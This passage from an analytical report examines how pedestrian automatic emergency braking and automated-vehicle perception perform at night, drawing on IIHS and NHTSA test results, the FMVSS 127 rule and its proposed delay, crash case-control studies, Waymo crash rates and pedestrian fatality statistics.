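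Cars with the system had 24 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, and those without it had 42. Much of that gap came from differences in car models, drivers and locations. After Cicchino adjusted for these and for headlight quality, the reduction was 27% (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%).

Insurance records don't show how much of a car's driving takes place in the dark. To compare light conditions, Cicchino therefore used another kind of crash as a yardstick: those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Pedestrian AEB should have no effect on these, so their number indicates how much the cars were on the road in each condition. Before adjustment for other factors, the calculation is

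odds ratio = (pedestrian crashes / rear-end hits, with AEB) / (pedestrian crashes / rear-end hits, without AEB)

If cars with the system had 20 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times another vehicle hit them from behind, and cars without it had 30, the odds ratio would be 0.67, a reduction of a third. Only 646 of the pedestrian crashes had enough detail for this analysis.

| Light | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% confidence interval |
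|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |

The estimate for unlit roads is very uncertain because it is based on about 70 crashes. A reduction of up to 25% would fit the data, so the result doesn't show that pedestrian AEB causes crashes or that it prevents none. But the difference between unlit roads and daylight is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

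Unlit roads also tend to be faster, and Cicchino found no benefit at speed limits of 50 mph or more. She adjusted for the speed limit in comparing light conditions, so speed probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although she didn't know how fast the cars were going. According to the full study, which is reproduced in IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), most of the cars with pedestrian AEB also had headlights that switch to high beam automatically, and most of those without it did not. Automatic high beams should reduce night crashes, but the cars with pedestrian AEB still showed no benefit on unlit roads.

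Honda and Subaru cars account for 69% of the 1,483 crashes, so the findings apply mainly to those two manufacturers. The systems involved are also as old as the ones that failed every night run in AAA's 2019 test, which means the track and road results agree for that generation of cars.

Other studies have found smaller overall effects than Cicchino's 27%. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024) reports that pedestrian detection lowered crash risk by 8% in Sweden. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including pedestrians and cyclists. Both figures combine day and night.

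### Newer cars and night ratings

Ratings give better evidence about recent cars. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports the first night ratings, which covered 23 vehicles. Four earned the top rating of superior, seven were rated advanced, eight were rated basic and four earned no credit. In daytime ratings, 19 of the 23 were superior or advanced.

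The dummy crossed the road in front of the car in tests at car speeds of 12 and 25 mph, and stood at the edge of the lane, facing away, in tests at 25 and 37 mph. The surrounding light stayed below 1 lux. IIHS ran each test five times with low beams and five times with high beams. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy every time.

In the 2022 ratings, the Camry was superior, the Accord was advanced and the Malibu earned no credit. AAA's 2025 test put the three models in the same order. This agreement between two organisations, using cars from different years, suggests that the differences between models are real and lasting.

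Since 2024, IIHS has used a single pedestrian rating, with the adult-dummy tests run in the dark and the child-dummy test by day. In March 2026, it began to require the highest pedestrian rating, "good", for its top award, and 45 models qualified immediately (IIHS, 2026). The 2026 Mazda CX-5, whose 2023 version hit the dummy in 88% of the clothing study's runs, later earned the award too (IIHS, *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026).

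Manufacturers have improved their systems for the test conditions, but the improvement may not extend far beyond them. IIHS dresses its standard dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, so a car can earn a good rating without being tested with reflective clothing. The 2023 CR-V had an advanced night rating, yet it didn't slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

The test was also limited to speeds of 37 mph or less. Ford's Mustang Mach-E was one of the four vehicles rated superior at night in 2022, but the Mach-Es in the two BlueCruise crashes were traveling at about twice the test's top speed.

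## The US rule on braking for pedestrians in the dark

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on new cars, pickups and other light vehicles, and it includes pedestrian tests in near-total darkness. Unlike the IIHS and AAA tests, the standard is binding, so carmakers won't be able to sell new vehicles that fail it. The main deadline is September 2029, though NHTSA has proposed moving it to 2031.

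The rule includes night tests because most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), light vehicles killed 4,069 pedestrians in frontal collisions in 2019. Of these, 3,131 (77%) died in the dark, about half of them on roads with street lighting.

### Three scenarios in darkness

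The standard has six pedestrian scenarios, and three of them include night tests.

| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Daylight | Dark, low beams | Dark, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the right, in line with the car's centre at impact | 10–60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult walking from the right, nearer the car's right edge at impact | 10–60 | Yes | No | No |
| Adult running from the left | 10–60 | Yes | No | No |
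| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Yes | No | No |
| Adult standing in the road, facing away | 10–55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the dark tests, light on the track, excluding the car's own lamps, must be no more than 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon. The daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux. The car has to pass with low beams and high beams separately, so a carmaker can't rely on automatic high beams.

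NHTSA may test at any speed in the range. The car must warn the driver and brake automatically, without touching the dummy, so a car that slows from 60 to 5 km/h before contact still fails.

At 60 km/h (37 mph), a car under full braking stops in about 15 metres. If the software and brakes need another half second, the car has to recognise the dummy from about 24 metres away. Even low beams light the dummy's legs well at that distance. The tests therefore mainly show whether a camera can recognise a partly lit person at short range, rather than a faint one far away.

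### Car-to-car tests only in daylight

The regulation specifies that testing with a vehicle ahead "is conducted during daylight", although summaries of the standard can leave the impression that it also tests braking for other cars at night.

The confusion may come from a separate requirement that the braking system operate at speeds up to 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles and 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians, under general conditions that include darkness. This only requires the car to have a system that works at those speeds. The car must avoid contact only in the specified tests, which go up to 80 km/h when the vehicle ahead is stationary, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes.

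NHTSA had some reason to leave out tests in the dark. In 2023 it drove six recent models towards a stationary dummy car by day and by night, and the results were nearly the same. One car that failed the test at 70 km/h hit the dummy at 21 to 22 km/h in daylight and 21 to 27 km/h in the dark.

Those tests don't reach the speeds of the BlueCruise crashes, in which both Fords were travelling at more than 115 km/h. Standard 127 also has no test of whether a car stops for a stationary car at night, although nearly 800 of the 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes that NHTSA counted for 2019 happened in the dark.

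### The six cars behind the rule

NHTSA's 2023 proposal drew on tests from 2020, some of which were run in the dark, with and without overhead lighting. No car in the 2020 tests met every requirement that NHTSA later adopted. For the final rule, the agency relied on newer tests of the same six models it had used for the car-to-car comparison: a BMW iX, Ford F-150 Lightning, Hyundai Ioniq 5, Mazda CX-90, Nissan Pathfinder and Toyota Corolla Hybrid.

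The next table shows how many of the six avoided the pedestrian dummy at the top test speed.

| Scenario | Top speed (km/h) | Daylight | Dark, high beams | Dark, low beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right, centre | 60 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Standing | 55 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Walking along the road | 65 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With high beams, the cars succeeded in 15 of 18 cases, almost as many as the 16 in daylight. With low beams, they succeeded in 8. Two cars with low beams avoided the standing dummy only at speeds up to 20 and 30 km/h, respectively, and one never avoided the walking dummy in the dark with either beam. The difference between high and low beams suggests a perception problem, as it did in the IIHS tests.

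One car avoided the dummy at every speed tested. NHTSA relies heavily on that car to argue that the night requirements are achievable. The car cost less than the market average, which suggests that the requirements can be met without expensive sensors.

The top speeds overstate how well some of the other cars performed, because a few hit the dummy at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds. In the crossing test, the pedestrian's angle from straight ahead may explain this. That angle stays constant when the car and pedestrian are on a collision course, and it is larger when the car is slower. For a dummy walking at 5 km/h, it is about 5 degrees when the car travels at 60 km/h but 27 degrees at 10 km/h. At 27 degrees, the dummy is near or beyond the edge of some forward cameras' view and outside the brightest part of the headlamp beam.

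### Practicability, false braking and cost

Carmakers objected mainly to the no-contact requirement. Their US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that one successful model didn't prove that the whole fleet could comply. Even the Corolla, the best car in the car-to-car tests, hit the dummy in three of five runs when the vehicle ahead braked from 80 km/h.

After NHTSA issued the rule, the Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and Glickenhaus, a small sports car maker, asked it to reconsider. Their requests included allowing contact at up to 10 km/h and letting a car pass if it succeeds in, for example, five of seven runs.

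The request for repeat runs has some merit. A car that avoids the dummy in 98% of runs would have an 89% chance of passing all six night combinations of scenario and beam if NHTSA ran each once. If NHTSA ran each five times, the car would have only a 55% chance of avoiding a collision in all 30 runs. But a five-of-seven rule would be lenient, because a car that hits the dummy in 10% of runs would pass a given test 97% of the time.

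NHTSA (2024) rejected both requests that November. It said that the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology, and that a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every requirement. It also cited rapid progress in an IIHS test at 70 km/h, where the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. That is good evidence of improvement in braking for cars, but little evidence of how well they brake for pedestrians on an unlit road. The agency made some small corrections, none of which relaxed the night tests.

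The Alliance also warned that requiring no contact would cause more false braking. The standard has two tests for false braking, both in daylight, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars at 80 km/h. A carmaker could therefore lower its detector's confidence threshold at night to pass the pedestrian tests, and these tests would not detect any extra false alarms. Drivers would notice them, and NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect, so carmakers have other reasons not to lower the threshold too far. Still, a night test for false braking would address the objection better than either existing test.

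Carmakers said that NHTSA had wrongly assumed their cars already had the necessary hardware, and that redesigns outside the normal product cycle would be expensive. Some wanted up to eight years to comply. NHTSA partly agreed, and before issuing the rule it added to its estimate the cost of a radar for the 5% of new vehicles that would need one and moved the deadline from three or four years to about five. It estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year, a little over $20 per new vehicle at typical US sales, and save at least 362 lives a year, including people in rear-end crashes. When the petitioners raised costs again, the agency replied that it had already considered them fully.

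In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the rule. NHTSA's spring 2025 agenda included a proposal to change the standard's first deadline and its test requirements, according to the law firm Sidley. That September, NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings by one year, to the 2027 model year.

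### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although the announcement's title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that the extension is final.

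NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The announcement gives no pass rates or speeds, so it doesn't show how far the cars fell short or whether low beams were again the main difficulty. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, NHTSA had cited the pace of progress as evidence that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline.

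Other recent results don't settle which view is right. The four models in AAA's 2025 night test avoided the pedestrian in 60% of runs, while 45 models had earned IIHS's top pedestrian rating by March 2026. But the IIHS crossing test only goes up to 25 mph, while the federal one goes up to 37 mph. A car needs more than twice as much distance to stop from 37 mph as from 25 mph.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and finds it remarkable that the industry could not comply in the three years that remain. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up deployment of automated vehicles.

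The 90% figure is weaker support than it sounds, because having automatic braking is very different from passing these tests. On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had completed a voluntary pledge to fit the technology to nearly all light vehicles. The 2016 pledge covers low-speed braking for vehicles ahead and doesn't require cars to detect pedestrians, by day or night.

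If NHTSA's estimate is right and no carmaker improves its cars before the deadline, selling non-compliant models for two more years would lead to roughly 700 additional deaths over the time those cars are on the road. The actual number should be lower, because the agency expected many models to comply early as part of normal redesigns.

Advocates also worries about the content of the rule. NHTSA is asking for comments and data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, so the final version could change more than the date. The only changes to the tests mentioned in the announcement are clearer speed tolerances and a procedure for checking that a car can detect faults in its own system.

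### Pedestrians outside the test conditions

A car that fully met the standard would perform much better at night than most of the six cars NHTSA tested. It would also have passed on low beams, which drivers use when other traffic is near. But during the tests, no other vehicle may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path unless the scenario calls for it, which rules out an oncoming car in the next lane. The test car also may not drive towards a low moon. The tests therefore don't expose the camera to veiling glare that would hide a dark coat on a real road.

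The US test also has no street lamps. In 2019, the fronts of light vehicles killed 1,621 pedestrians on lit roads at night and 1,464 on unlit ones. A car that can stop for a pedestrian at 0.2 lux will usually do so more easily on a lit street, but street lamps create pools of light and silhouettes that the test never produces. Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, introduced night tests in 2018 that cover part of this gap. Pedestrians cross a street-lit track in front of cars on low beams, and walk along an unlit one ahead of cars on high beams. However, Euro NCAP gives partial credit for slowing down, and carmakers can still sell cars that score badly.

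The US night tests use only dummies of adults on foot, which either stand still or move along a fixed path. None represents a child, cyclist or wheelchair user, and none wears the reflective strips that stopped two of the three cars in IIHS's clothing study from braking. No dummy crosses from the left in the dark, although US low beams send less light to that side to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. Elaine Herzberg was crossing from the left in Tempe, pushing a bicycle, and the Uber car was travelling at 44 mph, faster than in any of the standard's pedestrian tests. Almost half of the 2019 deaths were on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more.

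## How much perception error happens in darkness

NHTSA justified the night tests in its braking rule by citing the share of pedestrian deaths that happen in the dark. For perception software, the equivalent share is the fraction of all missed road users that are missed at night. It depends on both how well the software detects road users and how much the car drives at night. This share differs from the error rate at night, which is the fraction of night-time encounters in which the software misses a road user.

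Suppose a car encounters 1,000 road users, 80% of them by day.

| Light | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Night | 200 | 8% | 16 |

Night accounts for a fifth of the encounters but half of the misses, because the miss rate at night is four times the daytime rate. If engineers halved the daytime miss rate to 1% and changed nothing else, night's share of misses would rise from 50% to 67%, although the car would miss fewer people overall. A rising share therefore doesn't mean detection at night is getting worse.

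The general relation is

night share of misses = n × r / (n × r + 1 − n)

where n is the fraction of encounters that happen at night and r is the night miss rate divided by the day miss rate.

### One detector, many shares

The ratio of night to day failure rates, r, varies widely among tests that put the same detector or car through both conditions. On the KAIST recordings, the YOLOv5 detector missed 19.0% of pedestrians by day and 30.8% at night using colour images, so r was 1.6. In AAA's 2025 track tests, four cars hit the dummy in 2 of 20 runs by day and 8 of 20 at night, so r was 4. The six cars that NHTSA tested at top speed for its braking rule failed in 2 of 18 cases by day. At night they failed in 3 with high beams and 10 with low beams, so r was 1.5 and 5 respectively. The track figures count failures of the whole braking system, not only missed detections.

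The night fraction, n, varies just as much. Night accounts for roughly 10% of the recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset, about 12% of the scenes in nuScenes and 40% of the images in BDD100K. For each dataset, the table shows what share of a detector's misses would happen at night if its encounters were split between day and night in the same proportions as the data.

| Collection | Night fraction | Night share of misses, r = 1.6 | Night share of misses, r = 4 |
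|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| nuScenes | 12% | 18% | 35% |
| BDD100K | 40% | 52% | 73% |

A researcher could therefore report that 15% or 52% of the same detector's errors happen at night, depending on the collection. The people who assembled these collections chose how much night driving to include, so the night fractions don't describe ordinary traffic. Labeled encounters with people aren't exactly proportional to recording time either, because fewer people are usually on the street at night and annotators can't label the ones they can't see.

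No single figure for the share of perception errors that happen in darkness can hold for automated driving in general. If 10% to 40% of driving is at night, and the error rate at night is 1.5 to 5 times the daytime rate, the range found in NHTSA's tests, then darkness accounts for 14% to 77% of errors.

### Odds of 5.25 at dawn or dusk

Crash records are another way to look for the effect of light. The best-known result comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which used 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles and 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. It reported that crashes of automated vehicles were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk.

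Medical researchers developed the case-control design to study rare diseases. They compare how many people with a disease (the cases) and how many without it (the controls) had an earlier exposure, such as smoking. In a matched study, each case gets controls who are similar in other respects, such as age, so that differences in these respects don't distort the comparison.

Abdel-Aty and Ding compared crashes of automated cars (the cases) with crashes of human-driven cars (the controls). They matched each case to five controls at the same place, or at a similar place within 5 miles, and controlled for road type, day of the week and time of day. They used five controls because adding a sixth barely changed the estimates.

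Their model, a conditional logistic regression, considers each set of six crashes and estimates how likely each one is to be the automated car's:

probability for one crash = exp(β · x) / sum of exp(β · x) over all six crashes

Here x lists the conditions of a crash, and β gives the weight of each condition. For dawn or dusk, β is 1.658, and exp(1.658) is 5.25. Suppose a set contains six otherwise identical crashes, and only one happened at dusk. The model gives a probability of 5.25 / (5.25 + 5), or 51%, that the dusk crash was the automated car's. If there were no link to dusk, the probability would be one in six, or 17%.

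The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.6 to 10.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the data include only crashes, so the ratio compares crashes with one another and doesn't measure the risk of crashing at dusk.

The odds ratio could be 5 or higher even if automated cars were no more dangerous than human drivers at dusk. If automated cars drove 10% of their miles at dusk and human drivers 2%, and each group's crash rate were the same in all light, the odds ratio would be 5.4. If both groups drove the same share of their miles at dusk, it would be 5 if automated cars crashed as often as human drivers at dusk and a fifth as often the rest of the time. Matching on time of day limits the effect of differences in dusk driving, but 6 p.m. can be dusk in one month and full daylight in another.

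### Fourteen crashes

Abdel-Aty and Ding based the 5.25 figure on a matched study of 548 California crashes involving Level 4 cars, which are built to do all the driving within set limits. They left out the partial-automation crashes, which made up about half of the 2,100. Their supplementary tables imply that only 14 of the 548 happened at dawn or dusk.

| Light | Level 4, matched study | All automated vehicles | Human-driven |
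|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 75.6% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Dark, with street lighting | 21.5% | 20.8% | 27.5% |
| Dark, without street lighting | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.9% |

Dawn and dusk account for a smaller share of the Level 4 crashes than of the human-driver crashes, the opposite of the headline result. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 0.5. Matching and adjustment for ten other variables raised the odds ratio tenfold.

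Adjusting for other variables can validly reverse a result, but a change this large needs an explanation. If the other variables had no effect, a ratio of 5.25 would require only about 14 of the 2,740 matched human crashes (0.5%) to have happened at dawn or dusk, a tenth of the share among all human crashes. Some of the difference may come from who recorded the lighting conditions, since companies report their own automated cars' crashes in California while police report most of the human ones.

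Other estimates in the same model also look strange beside the raw percentages. Cars ran off the road in 1.8% of the Level 4 crashes and 1.7% of the human ones, yet the model's odds ratio for running off the road is 0.021. Cars entering a traffic lane made up 9.0% of the Level 4 crashes and 3.0% of the human ones, but the odds ratio is 0.267. The dawn-and-dusk result therefore needs confirmation from other data before anyone treats it as a property of automated cars.

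The final model has no variable for full darkness, so there is no odds ratio for it. Night crashes are part of the group that the model compares with dawn and dusk crashes. In the raw figures, 22% of the Level 4 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 28% of the crashes of human-driven vehicles. Only two of the 548 Level 4 crashes happened on unlit roads, too few to tell how Level 4 cars perform there. The share on unlit roads is much higher in the mixed group of 2,100, probably because drivers use partial automation on highways, while Level 4 cars mostly work in cities.

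Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt slowly to changing light, and that shadows and reflections may confuse them. Both explanations are possible, but the crash records contain no sensor data to test them, and many of the crashes can't have come from a failure to detect something ahead. Their wider set of Level 4 crashes includes 319 rear-end collisions with human-driven cars. In 252 of these, the human-driven car ran into the automated car. In the other 67, the automated car ran into the human-driven one, but a person was driving the automated car 72% of the time, so a car driving itself ran into the one in front in about 19 cases.

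A perception error can contribute to a rear-end crash if the car brakes for something that isn't there and is hit from behind. Perception failures at night can also have little to do with the dark. In the Tempe crash, for example, the software detected Elaine Herzberg but kept reclassifying her.

*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, a later review, also mentions a study by Tu and colleagues which found that automated test cars adapted poorly to low light, poor road alignment and complex traffic. The review groups these conditions together, so it gives no separate figure for darkness.

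### Disengagements and missing mileage

In 2022, California operators reported 150 crashes and 2,376 disengagements, in which the software hands back control or the test driver takes over. But the number of disengagements depends heavily on how operators report them. It fell from 66,049 in 2018 to 1,972 in 2019, although the cars drove a third more miles, and better perception is unlikely to explain a drop that steep.

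Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a 2016 study by Dixit and colleagues that attributed 56% of disengagements to system failures, a category that includes more than perception failures. Counting perception failures by lighting would show what share happened at night, but calculating a rate would also require the number of miles driven in each kind of light. The yearly mileage totals that Abdel-Aty and Ding use don't separate day from night.

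US federal crash reports have the same limitation. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled 2,450 incidents that operators of automated cars reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2026. Because few operators publish their mileage, Jang compared the mix of crash types with that of human drivers instead of calculating crash rates.

Jang used a language model to extract details from the operators' written accounts, then checked them against the reports' standard fields. Jang could check the lighting details in only 40% of the accounts, and the model was right in 86% of those. An analysis of these accounts by lighting would therefore rely on weak data.

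Jang's clearest result is that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. The method resembles Cicchino's use of rear-end hits to measure exposure. If driverless cars often failed to detect vehicles ahead, they would probably be the rear vehicle more often.

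### Robotaxi crashes by the hour

Waymo publishes its mileage, and its researchers have calculated crash rates by time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its benchmark for human drivers is based on police crash data and hourly traffic counts.

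Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 3:59 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Waymo had lower rates than human drivers in every period, both for crashes with any injury and for crashes with airbag deployments. After the researchers matched the human benchmark to where and when Waymo drives, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower.

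The share of errors that happen in darkness depends heavily on how much driving is done then. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that 1.5% of human mileage is driven overnight and that Waymo's own fleet drives proportionally four times as much in those hours, or about 6%. If a driver on the human schedule crashes four times as often per mile overnight as they do on average, 6% of their crashes happen overnight. On Waymo's schedule, the same driver would have about 21% of their crashes overnight without driving any differently.

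Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them (53%) between 8 p.m. and 3:59 a.m. The nighttime share depends on how badly people drive at those hours, when more of them are tired or drunk, so it doesn't measure how well Waymo's sensors work in the dark.

An automated car can outperform human drivers at night and still perform worse at night than by day. If human drivers crash four times as often at night as by day, and an automated car's crash rate is 80% lower than theirs both day and night, the automated car also crashes four times as often at night. To find the effect of darkness on the car, researchers would have to compare its day and night crash rates on similar roads and in similar traffic.

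Clock time is also only a rough guide to how dark it is. In San Francisco, the sun is still up at 8 p.m. in late June, but it is dark by 5:30 p.m. in December. Because Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, a low crash rate in true darkness would be weak evidence of how well their cameras perform there.

Similar rates aren't available for most other operators. In a separate study of crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The other operators accounted for 70 of the study's 159 crashes.

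### Pedestrian deaths after dark

With human drivers, most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2025) reports that 7,314 pedestrians were killed in US traffic in 2023. Of these, 77% died in the dark, 19% in daylight, and 2% each at dawn and dusk. The following year's edition puts the share in the dark at 76%.

Turning this share into a rate requires an estimate of what fraction of encounters between cars and pedestrians happen in the dark. If a fifth did, an encounter in the dark would be about 13 times as likely to be fatal as one in other light. If a third did, it would be about 7 times as likely.

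Seasonal differences are better evidence that light itself matters. The hours from 6 to 8:59 p.m., which are dark in winter and mostly light in summer, account for 34% of winter pedestrian deaths but only 12% of summer ones. From 9 to 11:59 p.m., the share is 18% in winter and 35% in summer. Drinking and tiredness are unlikely to shift by three hours with the sunset, so much of the difference probably comes from drivers having trouble seeing people in the dark.

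The 77% does not measure missed detections, even for human drivers. In 46% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2023, the driver, the pedestrian or both had been drinking. The pedestrian was over the usual legal limit for driving in 30% of the crashes, and a driver was over it in 16%. Replacing the driver with software would remove only the driver's drinking as a factor. An automated car that detected people equally well by day and night could still have most of its fatal pedestrian crashes after dark, if that is when people step into fast roads without warning.

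### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, EA26002, concerns "reduced roadway visibility" from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It is not evidence about night driving, although the phrase is easy to misread that way. The case covered four crashes and 2.4 million cars when NHTSA opened it in October 2024, and nine crashes and 3.2 million cars by March 2026.

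Sun glare occurs only in daylight, but fog and dust can occur at any hour, and NHTSA's published summaries don't sort the nine crashes by time of day. The one fatal crash killed a pedestrian on an Arizona highway in November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese report on the settlement of the family's lawsuit, the victim had left her car in sun glare to help direct traffic after an earlier crash.

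NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary darkness. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, the agency limits the term to conditions that a car "cannot clear", and it treats darkness as something that headlights may clear. The definition could therefore leave out cases where dipped headlights barely reach a person in dark clothes.

Darkness and sun glare also need different remedies, since a longer exposure helps a camera in the dark but brings a camera facing the sun closer to saturation. It would therefore be wrong to count the nine crashes as night-time errors or to cite them as evidence that Tesla's cameras work well in the dark.

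The count of nine is probably too low, even for the category it covers. NHTSA reports that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes that happened with the system on, and may have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it added six more recent incidents to analyse.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the data needed to calculate a proper error rate. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to supply its monthly mileage in each driving mode and the date and time of every relevant crash. For the software that recognises a degraded view, NHTSA also asked for the number of correct and missed detections, and the number of test examples that show fog, glare or dust. It did not ask Tesla to split the mileage by lighting or to count test examples that show darkness.
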